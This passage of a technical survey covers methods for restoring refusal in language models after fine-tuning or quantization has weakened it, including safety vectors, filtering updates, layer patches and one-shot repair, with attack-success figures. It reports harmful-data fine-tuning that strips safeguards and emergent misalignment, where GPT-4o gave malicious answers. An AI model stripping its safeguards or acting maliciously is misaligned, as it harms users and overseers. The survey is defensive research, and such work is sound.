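The shared starting point matters because a weight in a given position can have quite different roles in two separately trained models.

Any two weight updates of the same shape can be added together. Their effects on behavior add up almost exactly when the updates are small, but may not when they are large, because a network multiplies weights together. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Raising either weight alone to 2 raises the output by 1. If these effects added up, raising both weights would give an output of 3, but it gives 4. If each update is only 0.1, the expected output is 1.2 and the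 actual output is 1.21.

Repair also requires each update to change the model's behavior only on its own kind of input, a condition that Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *EnchTable*. A safety update that met this condition would change only the answers to harmful requests. Real updates meet it only roughly, so most of these methods include a step to limit the overlap.

### Adding a safety vector

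Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to lost refusal and called the method RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning adds a useful task update, δ_task, and also subtracts some amount λ of a safety vector, δ_safe. The repair adds an amount γ of the same vector back:

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + δ_task − λ·δ_safe + γ·δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the last two terms cancel and only the useful update remains. But the provider doesn't know λ, which differs between customers.

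To compute δ_safe, Bhardwaj and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted it from the original. They didn't subtract the base model from the aligned model because that difference also contains what the model learned about being helpful. The provider has to compute δ_safe only once for each kind of fine-tuning (LoRA or full-parameter). An optional extra step sets a random 30% of the customer's update to zero and divides the rest by 0.7, much like random retention in SafePatching.

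They tested the repair on models fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, coding and mathematics, with γ at 0.5 throughout. On three sets of harmful requests not used to make the vector, the repair lowered the average ASR from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with full-parameter fine-tuning. Task performance fell by about 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively.

The averages combine very different results. On a fourth set, which supplied the 100 questions for the vector, the repair reduced the ASR of the Hindi LoRA model from 21.2% to 6.2%, while the coding model's ASR fell from 46.4% but was still 20.9%. The vector also worked less well outside English. On a Vietnamese translation of the same set, it reduced the average ASR of the LoRA models from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama 2 model.

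### Choosing the repair strength

An invented example shows why one value of γ can't suit every customer. In this example, two numbers describe each weight update, the task skill it adds and the refusal it removes. A customer's update of (4, 3) adds 4 units of skill and removes 3 units of refusal. Adding a patch of (−0.5, −3) gives (3.5, 0), which restores all of the lost refusal and gives up only 0.5 units of skill.

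Another customer trains on more harmful data and gets an update of (4, 9). Restoring refusal takes three times the patch, (−1.5, −9), which leaves (2.5, 0). If the provider then applies the tripled patch to everyone, the update of a customer with harmless data goes from (4, 0) to (2.5, −9). That customer's model had lost no refusal, but now it loses skill and over-refuses. The table shows these cases, plus a third rule that scales the patch to the size of the customer's update.

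| Customer's update | Patch × 1 | Patch × 3 | Patch scaled to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3.5, 0) | (2.5, −6) | (3.5, 0) |
| (4, 9) | (3.5, 6) | (2.5, 0) | (3.0, 3.1) |
| (4, 0) | (3.5, −3) | (2.5, −9) | (3.6, −2.4) |

Real models show a similar conflict. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA at increasing strengths to two models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. The first model's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. They propose training a better patch in advance instead.

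EnchTable uses the third rule in the table. It multiplies the safety vector by

α = β · ‖Δ_customer‖ / ‖Δ_safe‖

where ‖·‖ is the size of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and β is a constant, normally 0.1. In the invented example, the three customers' updates have sizes of 5, 9.8 and 4. If β gives the first customer the patch at its original strength, the second gets 1.97 times the patch and the harmless one gets 0.8 times. The rule moves in the right direction, but the size of an update doesn't reveal how much of it is lost refusal.

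A second factor limits interference with the customer's task. For each layer, EnchTable computes a score s for how much the main patterns in the safety vector overlap with those in the customer's update. It then multiplies the layer's part of the safety vector by e^(−s). A layer with no overlap keeps its full patch, and a layer with a score of 1 keeps about 37% of it.

EnchTable also makes its safety vector differently. Like RESTA, it trains an aligned model on harmful answers and subtracts the result. During this training, however, it replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

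f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

For the product of two weights, this approximation gives 1.2 instead of 1.21 because it leaves out the interaction between the changes. A vector trained this way is meant to combine more cleanly with other updates. The method requires harmful training data, an aligned model with the same architecture as the customer's, and the pretrained weights, which are needed to compute the customer's update. One safety vector can then be used for every model with that architecture.

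In its best setting for a medical version of Llama 3, EnchTable reduced the ASR from 8.3% to 0.2% and left the score on medical questions almost unchanged, at 73.8%. Adding RESTA's vector to the same model raised the ASR to 23.3%, so a safety vector can make a model less safe. The aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 3.0% on these requests. EnchTable's repaired model was below that, so it may have overshot, as in the invented example. The main tests of both methods can't confirm this because they measured only harmful answers and task scores, not refusals of harmless requests.

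Wu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on a coding model. The complete method, applied to the attention layers, cut the ASR from 80.2% to 2.9% and the coding score from 67.4% to 63.2%. With ordinary harmful training instead of the straight-line approximation, the ASR was 63.7% and the coding score 57.7%, which is good evidence that the approximation helps. Without scaling, the ASR was 80.6% and the coding score stayed at 67.4%, so the unscaled vector was apparently too small to have much effect. The paper presents scaling as a way to reduce interference, but it seems mainly to have enlarged the vector.

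As β increased, the ASR fell to its lowest value at a β of about 0.12 and then rose again, while the coding score kept falling. The two-number example can't reproduce this rise, because a stronger patch there always means more refusal. In a real network, a patch that is too strong may damage the model.

### Filtering the customer's update

It is hard to tell which part of an update removes refusal, but a provider that could do so could delete that part and keep the rest. In the invented example, all three customers would then end at (4, 0), and the provider would not have to choose a repair strength.

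Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compare the customer's update with the change that alignment originally made. For each weight matrix, they compute

V = W_aligned − W_base

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

and multiply the customer's LoRA update, ΔW, by C. They then measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and C·ΔW. If it is below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with C·ΔW, and otherwise they leave it alone. This needs no data and no training, only the base and aligned weights, which the makers of open models often publish.

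For example, let V have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), meaning that alignment changed the first direction ten times as much as the second. C then has approximately the rows (0.995, 0) and (0, 0.01). Multiplying a column (1, 1) of the customer's update by C gives (0.995, 0.01), almost erasing the second entry. The cosine similarity between the two columns is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 would trigger the replacement and a threshold of 0.35 would not.

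After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA reduced its ASR, as scored by a keyword judge, from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as the original model's. The repaired model also nearly matched the original on MT-Bench (6.34 versus 6.31) and in harmfulness score. Hsu and colleagues applied C to every LoRA layer in this test, which may have removed almost all of the update. That is the right outcome when all the data are harmful, but the provider could also have achieved it by discarding the update.

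A mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 harmful examples is a better test because it also teaches the model a useful skill that the repair should preserve. Safe LoRA cut the ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still well above the original model's 34%. This required changing only about 11% of the LoRA layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35%, so the threshold has to be set for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a method that merges selected layers, tested Safe LoRA with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

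Hsu and colleagues' explanation for these results is less convincing than the results. They reason that projecting an update onto the directions of V keeps it in a space that represents safety. But an update that undoes part of the alignment also lies in that space, so an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, would leave it unchanged. If V is square and invertible, the exact formula leaves every update unchanged. Yet the paper reports a low harmfulness score with the exact formula, which may mean that V was not invertible in practice or that rounding errors affected the calculation. The usual formula for C, which isn't a true projection, shrinks the update most in the directions that alignment changed least, and this may explain much of the benefit.

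Safe Delta (2025) also filters the customer's update. Li and colleagues describe it and Safe LoRA with one general formula:

θ_repaired = θ_base + P₁·Δ_customer + P₂·Δ_patch

The matrices P₁ and P₂ determine how much of each update is kept, and a coefficient sets how strict they are. Safe Delta needs the aligned weights and, in this formulation, a safety patch, which Li and colleagues made from 5,000 harmful examples. In their tests on mixtures of harmful and useful data, Safe Delta reached a safety rate of at least 98%, but one Llama model's mathematics score fell from 40% to 2%, so the filter can evidently remove useful skills along with harmful behavior.

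*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) presents IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate"), which filters individual entries of the update. It identifies and removes the entries that make the model less safe, returning those weights to their values from before fine-tuning, and then recalibrates the remaining entries. Recalibration makes sense because the customer's training adjusted all of the entries together. If one entry adds 0.3 to an output and another subtracts 0.1, removing the second raises their total from 0.2 to 0.3, so the first has to shrink to bring the total back to 0.2.

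Farn and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler repair, merging the model from before fine-tuning with the model from after it. A weighted average that gives the fine-tuned model a share k is

θ_merged = (1 − k)·θ_aligned + k·θ_tuned = θ_aligned + k·Δ_customer

This kind of merging shrinks the customer's update, so it needs no safety data and no third model. With k at 0.5, the invented updates (4, 3) and (4, 0) become (2, 1.5) and (2, 0). The harmless customer's model does not over-refuse, but it loses half of the new skill. Merging is worthwhile only if a real model regains refusal faster than it loses skill as k falls. That is plausible, since Kim and colleagues also reduced the damage to refusal by averaging weights during training.

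### Replacing or deleting weights

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, overwrite damaged weights with weights from a safer reference model. To make the reference, they start with a model W₀ that learned safe answers through supervised fine-tuning, then give it preference training to get a safer model, W_a. They then continue in the same direction:

W_ref = (1 + β)·W_a − β·W₀

With β at 0.9, a weight that went from 0.50 in W₀ to 0.47 in W_a becomes 0.443 in the reference.

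The repair then has three steps:

1. Find the 20% of neurons in the reference's LoRA matrices that matter most for safe answers, using a low-rank method similar to that of Wei and colleagues.
2. Compare these neurons with the same ones in the customer's model, layer by layer, and rank the layers by how much they differ.
3. Select layers at random, favoring those that changed most, and copy the reference's neurons into them.

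The repair itself needs no training, and Yi and colleagues call the method training-free. But its reference has to be trained on 2,000 harmful questions with safe answers and 2,000 preference pairs, and the provider must have used LoRA for the alignment.

An aligned Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with harmful examples making up 1–30% of the data. The repair lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 61.1% to 22.8% and left classification accuracy at about 95%. With 5% harmful examples, copying the selected neurons lowered the ASR from 56.6% to 20.4%, while copying random neurons lowered it only to 46.1%.

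Using the safer, extrapolated model as the reference also helped. On a news task, copying neurons from it left an attack success rate of 29.9%, compared with 44.4% for the ordinary aligned model. On mathematics, the rates were 25.1% and 41.5%. This fits the earlier finding that freezing safety-critical weights gives little protection. If fine-tuning changes other parts of the network, restoring the old weights isn't enough, but stronger replacements may partly make up for those changes.

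Antidote deletes weights instead. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, wanted a repair that would work whatever learning rate and number of passes the customer had chosen, since several earlier defenses failed when either was high. They run 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model and give each weight w a Wanda score:

score = average of |w| · ‖X‖

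The score multiplies the size of a weight by the size of X, the activation that the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with an activation of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of 2 with an activation of size 0.5 scores 1. Unlike the SNIP score, this score needs no gradients. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero, or 5% for mathematics.

Across five shares of harmful data, from none to half, Antidote lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B from 73.5% to 60.9%, so the model still answered most harmful requests. Accuracy on movie reviews fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the data contained no harmful examples, the ASR was 52.3% without Antidote and 52.9% with it, so deleting weights did not help customers whose models had lost refusal after training on harmless data.

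One likely reason is that weights with high scores on harmful text also matter for other text. To address this, Wei and colleagues excluded weights that were important for ordinary answers, but Antidote's formula has no such step. Yi and colleagues make a similar criticism. In a later test with Llama 3.1, *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that Antidote lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 84.9%.

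### Repairing two layers and choosing when to use them

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SLDR, goes beyond arithmetic by training a small repair for two layers and switching it on only for requests that look harmful.

To choose the layers, SLDR tests the aligned model before the customer's fine-tuning. It multiplies one layer's weights by 1 + α and then by 1 − α, with α at 0.1 or 0.2, and each time counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model refuses. The layer's score is

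κ = (refusals with 1 + α − refusals with 1 − α) / α

taking whichever α gives the larger value. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 scored +200 and the neighboring layer 12 scored −185. A score of +200 means 20 more refusals at an α of 0.1, or 40 more at 0.2. Strengthening one layer therefore made the model refuse more, while strengthening the layer next to it made the model refuse less.

After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a LoRA update on only the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. When a request arrives, SLDR compares its activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. The model uses the LoRA update only if the activations are closer on average to those of the harmful requests.

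This routing avoids the problem of repair strength because harmless requests go to the customer's unpatched model. In the invented example, a provider could use the tripled patch for harmful requests and leave the harmless customer's model at (4, 0) for ordinary ones. Routing depends on recognizing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and the probes of Cao and colleagues suggest that most models can still do this.

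For Llama 3.1 trained on movie reviews with 0–20% harmful data, SLDR reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 11.54% to 0.08%, and accuracy barely changed (92.4% to 92.3%). Mistral-7B had lost much more of its refusal behavior, and its ASR fell from 49.4% to 0.1%. The routing mainly preserved accuracy on the customer's task. Applying the repair to every request instead of routing lowered accuracy on a news task from 84.3% to 72.7% and reduced the ASR only from 0.3% to 0.1%.

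Jailbreaks were much harder to stop. The ASR fell only from 66.8% to 61.5% under one kind of jailbreak and from 18.2% to 15.5% under another. The 100 training requests contained nothing similar, and the routing may also have missed some disguised harmful requests.

The choice of layers matters less than the paper suggests. On Qwen2.5, the attack success rate was 3.2% with no defense, 0.9% after training other layers and 0.2% after training the two selected layers. Training the highest-scoring layer alone also brought it to 0.2%. On Mistral, the rate was 0.1% after training the two layers together, 0% after training the lowest-scoring layer alone and 0.2% after training other layers. The differences on Mistral are probably one or two answers in a thousand. A short round of training on 100 safe answers seems to account for most of the repair, although Zhang and colleagues call both layers essential.

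## Can a few examples, or a patch trained in advance, restore refusal?

Training on 100 safe answers accounted for most of SLDR's repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned damaged models for a minute or two on just one harmful question paired with a refusal. Afterward, the models refused harmful requests at least as often as they had before the damage.

### Choosing the example

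The candidates were 256 harmful questions, each with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Choosing among them is an optimization problem with two levels. At the lower level, the provider fine-tunes the damaged model on one candidate. At the upper level, the provider scores the result and looks for the candidate with the lowest score:

score = average KL(original‖repaired) on harmful requests + average KL(damaged‖repaired) on the customer's task

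The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as the original aligned model did and perform the customer's task as the fine-tuned model does. Suppose candidate A diverges from the aligned model by 0.10 on harmful requests and from the fine-tuned model by 0.30 on the customer's task, while candidate B diverges by 0.15 and 0.05. B is the better repair because its divergences add up to 0.20, compared with 0.40 for A, even though A restores refusal slightly better.

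The published formula also adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², where w lists the weight of each candidate. According to the paper, this term favors using few examples. But if the weights can be fractions that add up to 1, it favors using more, since the penalty is λ for one example with full weight and only λ/2 for two with half the weight each.

The example that worked best pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a refusal of two short sentences. Zhang and colleagues used this example for all their main repairs, training on it ten times with a learning rate of 0.00002.

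The repair does not depend heavily on careful selection. After 100 harmful examples had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 95.2%, three broadly worded questions brought it down to 0–0.3%. Results for questions about specific topics varied more, from 0.6% for illegal activity to 16.4% for malware, but even the worst of them undid most of the damage. A provider could probably use the published example rather than search for its own.

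### What one example restored

The table shows ASRs on HEx-PHI's 330 harmful requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 got ten.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
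| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |

The repair also worked after training on harmless data. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write database queries had raised its ASR to 12.4%. The ten examples brought it back to 0%, while its database score fell from 100.0% to 99.8%. For the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models, scores on database queries, mathematics and dialogue summaries fell by at most 0.3 points. Raising the number of harmful examples to 1,000 made almost no difference to the repaired models.

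Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen all ended up with lower attack success rates than they started with, so the repair adds refusals as well as restoring them. A model could also lower its rate by refusing more requests of every kind. The main tests can't rule this out, because none measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

In a variant of the method with an adjustable repair strength, the ASR dropped sharply once the strength passed 0.8, but above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score fell quickly. Training on more safety examples also reduced utility. In one of the successful examples, taken from an Anthropic dataset, the user asks to hear something bad and the model answers that it doesn't understand the question, which isn't really a refusal. Training on this example still brought the ASR of both Llama models and GPT-4.1 to 0%. That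 fits the finding of Joad and colleagues that different kinds of refusal share much of their mechanism, but it suggests that the example teaches a general reluctance to answer instead of a judgment about harm.

The repair was also much less consistent when Li and colleagues tried it on models fine-tuned with other harmful datasets.

The newest test with few examples used a different training method and a reasoning model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repaired VibeThinker-3B, a model built on Qwen2.5-3B, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and no example refusals. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, had a judge score the copies' answers, and moved the weights toward the best-scoring copies. They also pulled the weights back toward their starting values, because a version without this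 pull improved much less.

Unsafe outputs fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. The improvement is smaller than those in the table, but Qwen2.5-3B itself had a rate of 10.5%, so there wasn't much more to restore. The method needed few prompts but 90,000 generated answers. Latif and colleagues ran it once on one model and did not test over-refusal, so it is too early to say how well reasoning models in general recover.

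### Why one refusal might be enough

To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues argue that the gradient for refusals is low-rank, so training on different refusals pushes the model in much the same directions. They also argue that these directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training.

The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix. It can be split into a sum of rank-1 patterns, each a column times a row, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient in the top k patterns is

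share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

If three patterns have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the top pattern's share is 3² / (3² + 1² + 1²) = 9/11, or 82%. In the four open models, the top 20 of thousands of possible patterns had a combined share of 86–95%.

Much of this concentration may occur whatever the text is about, because each token contributes only one rank-1 pattern to the gradient. A text of 50 tokens can't produce more than 50 patterns. The paper describes safety gradients as the most concentrated, but its table includes no other kind of gradient for comparison. Guo and colleagues made such a comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. This supports the claim, although refusals also resemble one another more than science answers do.

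There is better evidence that one example can replace many. The main directions of a single refusal's gradient overlapped by 0.75–0.94 with those of the average gradient over all the candidates, where 1 is complete overlap. Adding only the top 20 patterns to a damaged model's weights also restored its safety to the original level.

The claim about opposite gradients has much less support. The paper states it in the introduction but doesn't report a measurement. The overlap score can't test the claim because it ignores signs, so a pattern and its exact negative overlap completely. The cosine similarity between a refusal's gradient and a harmful answer's gradient would measure how opposed they are, with −1 meaning exactly opposite.

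Training on refusals and training on harmful answers probably oppose each other to some extent, because the two responses compete for probability at the first token. Suppose a damaged model can start only with "Sorry", at a probability of 0.05, or "Sure", at 0.95. Training on the refusal pushes the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" by 0.95 and −0.95, and training on the harmful answer pushes them by −0.05 and 0.05. The pushes are in exactly opposite directions, and the one toward refusal is 19 times as strong, which would also help explain why the repair is so fast. Real models choose among many tokens, and the two responses have less in common further on, so the opposition should be weaker than in this example.

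Two related papers report gradient conflicts that differ from this one. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, reports that safety gradients often conflict with those of *harmless* tasks. *SafeGrad* (2025) reports that such conflicts weaken methods that train on the customer's data and safety data together, especially when much of the customer's data is harmful.

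Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many updates the repair needs. The limit grows with the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, not with the number of weights. This agrees with their experiments, in which Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all learned the refusal within ten passes. But the theorem covers only the loss on the training example, so it shows that a model can learn one refusal quickly but doesn't explain why the model then refuses requests about fraud or drugs. The relevant evidence for that is the overlap between refusals.

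### Recovery after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues used a few more examples to repair the Llama and Qwen models they had damaged with harmless data. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

The repair with 50 examples mostly preserved the models' remaining utility. MMLU scores rose slightly in all eight models with reported results. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, in models that had received about 10,000 examples of extra refusal training and then full-parameter fine-tuning. Their accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen, while random guessing would score 50%. In the versions fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

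Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" brought back many refusals without any training. After 100 harmless examples, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 85.70% to 34.85% in the Llama model with 256 examples of extra refusal training, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the one with about 10,000.

An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, and supplying one doesn't change the weights. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning overrode the model's ability to refuse but didn't erase it, which fits their output-routing account.

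This argument has a weakness. The 2024 tests of shallow alignment showed that even a base model tends to continue an apology with a refusal, so a model that had completely lost its alignment might do the same.

The difference between the two Llama versions is more informative. Both had the same harmless fine-tuning and the same kind of opening, but only the version with more refusal training recovered almost completely. Some of that training must have survived the fine-tuning in a form that the opening could bring out.

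The speed of recovery is ambiguous for a similar reason. Ten examples are very few compared with the 256 or 10,000 used in the extra refusal training, which suggests that the model was recovering an ability rather than learning it from scratch. But models can learn refusal quickly the first time, as the Llama-3-8B base model did when Qi, Wu and colleagues trained 1% of its weights. The missing control is to give the same ten examples to a model that never learned to refuse. If that model needed many more, the damaged one must have kept something useful.

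The strongest reason to think that refusal is overridden rather than erased is still that Cao and colleagues could use probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in every fine-tuned copy they tested. Together with the quick repairs, this finding makes complete erasure unlikely. It is less clear how much of the path from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it also survives.

A fixed apology is useful for this kind of diagnosis but not as a safety patch, because it would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

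### Reversing emergent misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that another kind of damage is also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The team produced it with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then continued training on secure code. After 35 updates on four examples each, only one of the model's answers to 44 test questions (0.1%) was misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous.

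Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well and left 0.5%. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health data seem to have suppressed the broad misbehavior more than the insecure coding that caused it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 updates.

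This resembles the recovery of refusal, but the two are separate. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse became misaligned in the same way, so emergent misalignment isn't simply a loss of refusal. Training on harmless data repaired the misaligned model, but it often weakens refusal in an aligned one. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

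### Training a patch in advance

All of these repairs require a training run for every damaged model. TRACE, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, trains one patch for each base model in advance and adds it to whatever model a customer makes from that base. The provider doesn't need the customer's data and doesn't have to choose a repair strength.

The provider needs some data of its own. Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails and 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the WizardLM dataset. They also paired each harmful question with the same one-sentence refusal.

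The patch φ is a LoRA update of rank 64 that starts at zero. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 3% as many entries as the matrix. Training starts from the aligned model's weights θ and alternates between damage and repair:

1. *Damage.* Switch the patch off and update the whole model on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of harmless ones: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).
2. *Repair.* Freeze the model, switch the patch on, and update only the patch, using a batch of refusals and a batch of harmless answers: φ ← φ − η∇L(θ + φ), with the gradient taken for φ alone.
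3. *Repeat.* Return to the first step with new batches and let the damage build up, for ten passes through the data.
4. *Deploy.* Discard the damaged model and keep the patch. Each customer's repaired model is θ_customer + φ.

The provider can't predict how much a customer will train or on what, so the patch has to work on many models, from almost undamaged to badly damaged. A patch's effect also depends on the rest of the network, so one that works on a particular model may do nothing for another.

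For example, suppose a patch consists of two numbers, p and q, and adds p·a + q·b to the score for refusing. The activations (a, b) are (2, 0) when the damage is slight and (0, 2) when it is severe. If the provider trains the patch only on the badly damaged model, p stays at zero because it has no effect there. The patch might then be (0, 3), which adds 6 to the score after severe damage and nothing after slight damage. Training on both models could give (3, 3), which adds 6 in both cases. It also adds 6 when the activations are (1, 1), halfway between the two cases, although the provider never trained it there.

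Li and colleagues tested the idea by leaving out parts of the training. The safety rates below are for a model fine-tuned on harmful data, and the MMLU scores appear to be for the original model with the patch added.

| How the patch was trained | Safety rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| On the original model only | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| On the final damaged model only | 9.0% | 66.4% |
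| Along the path, without harmless data in the damage step | 2.9% | 24.7% |
| Along the path, without harmless data in the repair step | 5.1% | 24.7% |
| Full method | 100% | 68.0% |

Training on the original model alone probably fails because that model already refuses, so the patch has little to learn. The patch trained on the final model also fails, which is good evidence for training along a path but doesn't show that the order of the models matters. A patch trained on a handful of saved models in random order might work just as well. Future work could also test whether the patch from the final model works at a higher strength.

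Without harmless data in both steps, the patch broke the model, which then repeated the same tokens over and over. These variants also have the lowest safety rates, although a model that only repeats tokens can't help anyone do harm. The judge, Llama Guard 3, apparently rates nonsense as unsafe when it follows a harmful question, so low safety rates in this study may overstate the danger.

With that caution, the main results are very good. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B on three harmful datasets of 100 to 1,000 examples. The patch raised the safety rate from 2–18% to 100% in all six cases. With 500 harmful examples mixed into useful data, it raised the rate from 1–20% to 94–100% and changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. Longer training, up to 30 passes through purely harmful data, never brought the patched models' safety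 rate below 98.7%.

A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed the improvement but found less initial damage. By its ratings, models fine-tuned on the three harmful datasets refused 23–58% of harmful requests before the repair and 94–100% after it.

Over-refusal is the main open question for TRACE as well. The patch's training data pairs every harmful question with the same stock refusal, and the harmless half consists of ordinary instructions, not requests that resemble the harmful ones. In the work on refusal triggers, that combination made models refuse many harmless requests. Li and colleagues limit their claims to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless and leave borderline ones to future work. An easy change to try would be to add alarming-sounding but harmless requests to the repair step.

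## Can refusal be restored after compression, or without changing the weights?

Quantization is often the last step before deployment. Rounding the weights can weaken refusals that every earlier step left intact, and it may undo a safety patch made for the full-precision weights.

### How much refusal quantization removes

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods. AWQ compresses the weights without further training. The other three also train the model on a small calibration dataset to make up for the lost precision. AQLM does this after rounding, while LLM-QAT and QLoRA do it during quantization. LLM-QAT can change every weight, but QLoRA trains only a LoRA update.

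The researchers used three calibration sets of ten examples each: ordinary conversations, harmless instructions with answers meant to weaken refusal, and harmful requests with harmful answers. Before quantization, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. These are the rates at four bits:

| Method | Llama: ordinary / indirect / harmful data | Gemma: ordinary / indirect / harmful data |
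|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% / 75.5% / 77.4% | 25.3% / 69.9% / 55.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% / 82.9% / 71.2% | 20.7% / 68.4% / 52.9% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% / 83.4% / 85.3% | 39.4% / 68.6% / 61.3% |

For harmful data, the paper's text and table disagree by up to 15 points, so those figures are only approximate. The rates for ordinary data matter more to an honest deployer, and they are also bad. This is a clear case of fragility because safety weakened while Llama's MT-Bench score stayed between 6.40 and 6.71, compared with 6.65 before quantization.

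The main cause may be training on the calibration data rather than rounding, since fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusal. Eight bits allow 256 values, compared with 16 at four bits, so rounding errors should be much smaller. Yet Llama's ASR with ordinary data was still 17.1% for AQLM, 15.1% for LLM-QAT and 41.7% for QLoRA. Precision mattered more below four bits. At two bits, the three rates were 40.1%, 36.9% and 82.0%.

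AWQ is a better test of rounding because it involves no training, but Chen and colleagues tested it under altered sampling settings that weaken refusal by themselves. Their main table gives AWQ an ASR of 42.4% on Llama at four bits, which should be compared with the unquantized model's 25.1% under the same sampling settings. Across six settings, AWQ raised ASR by 4–17 points at four bits and 3–16 points at eight. Quantization therefore weakens refusal even without training, though it is unclear why eight bits are almost as harmful as four.

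### Patching a quantized model

The deployer of a quantized model usually still has the original, which can supply the safer behavior. Q-resafe uses it as follows:

1. Give the same prompts to both models. Label the original model's answer as chosen and the quantized model's answer as rejected.
2. Rank the quantized model's weights by SNIP score and select the top share, τ. Repeat the ranking every 1,000 steps, since the important weights change during training.
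3. Train a LoRA update on the pairs with DPO, changing only the entries that correspond to the selected weights.
4. Round the update to the quantized model's precision and add it to the weights.

The patch requires no labeled answers and can use ordinary prompts. With ordinary conversations as the data, the patched Llama model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.8% at four bits, 5.9% at three and 12.4% at two. After calibration on harmful or indirectly harmful data, the patched model's ASR was about 14%, much lower than without the patch but well above the original 0.3%.

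The next table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues varied τ on the four-bit Llama model.

| Share of weights selected | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no patch) | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

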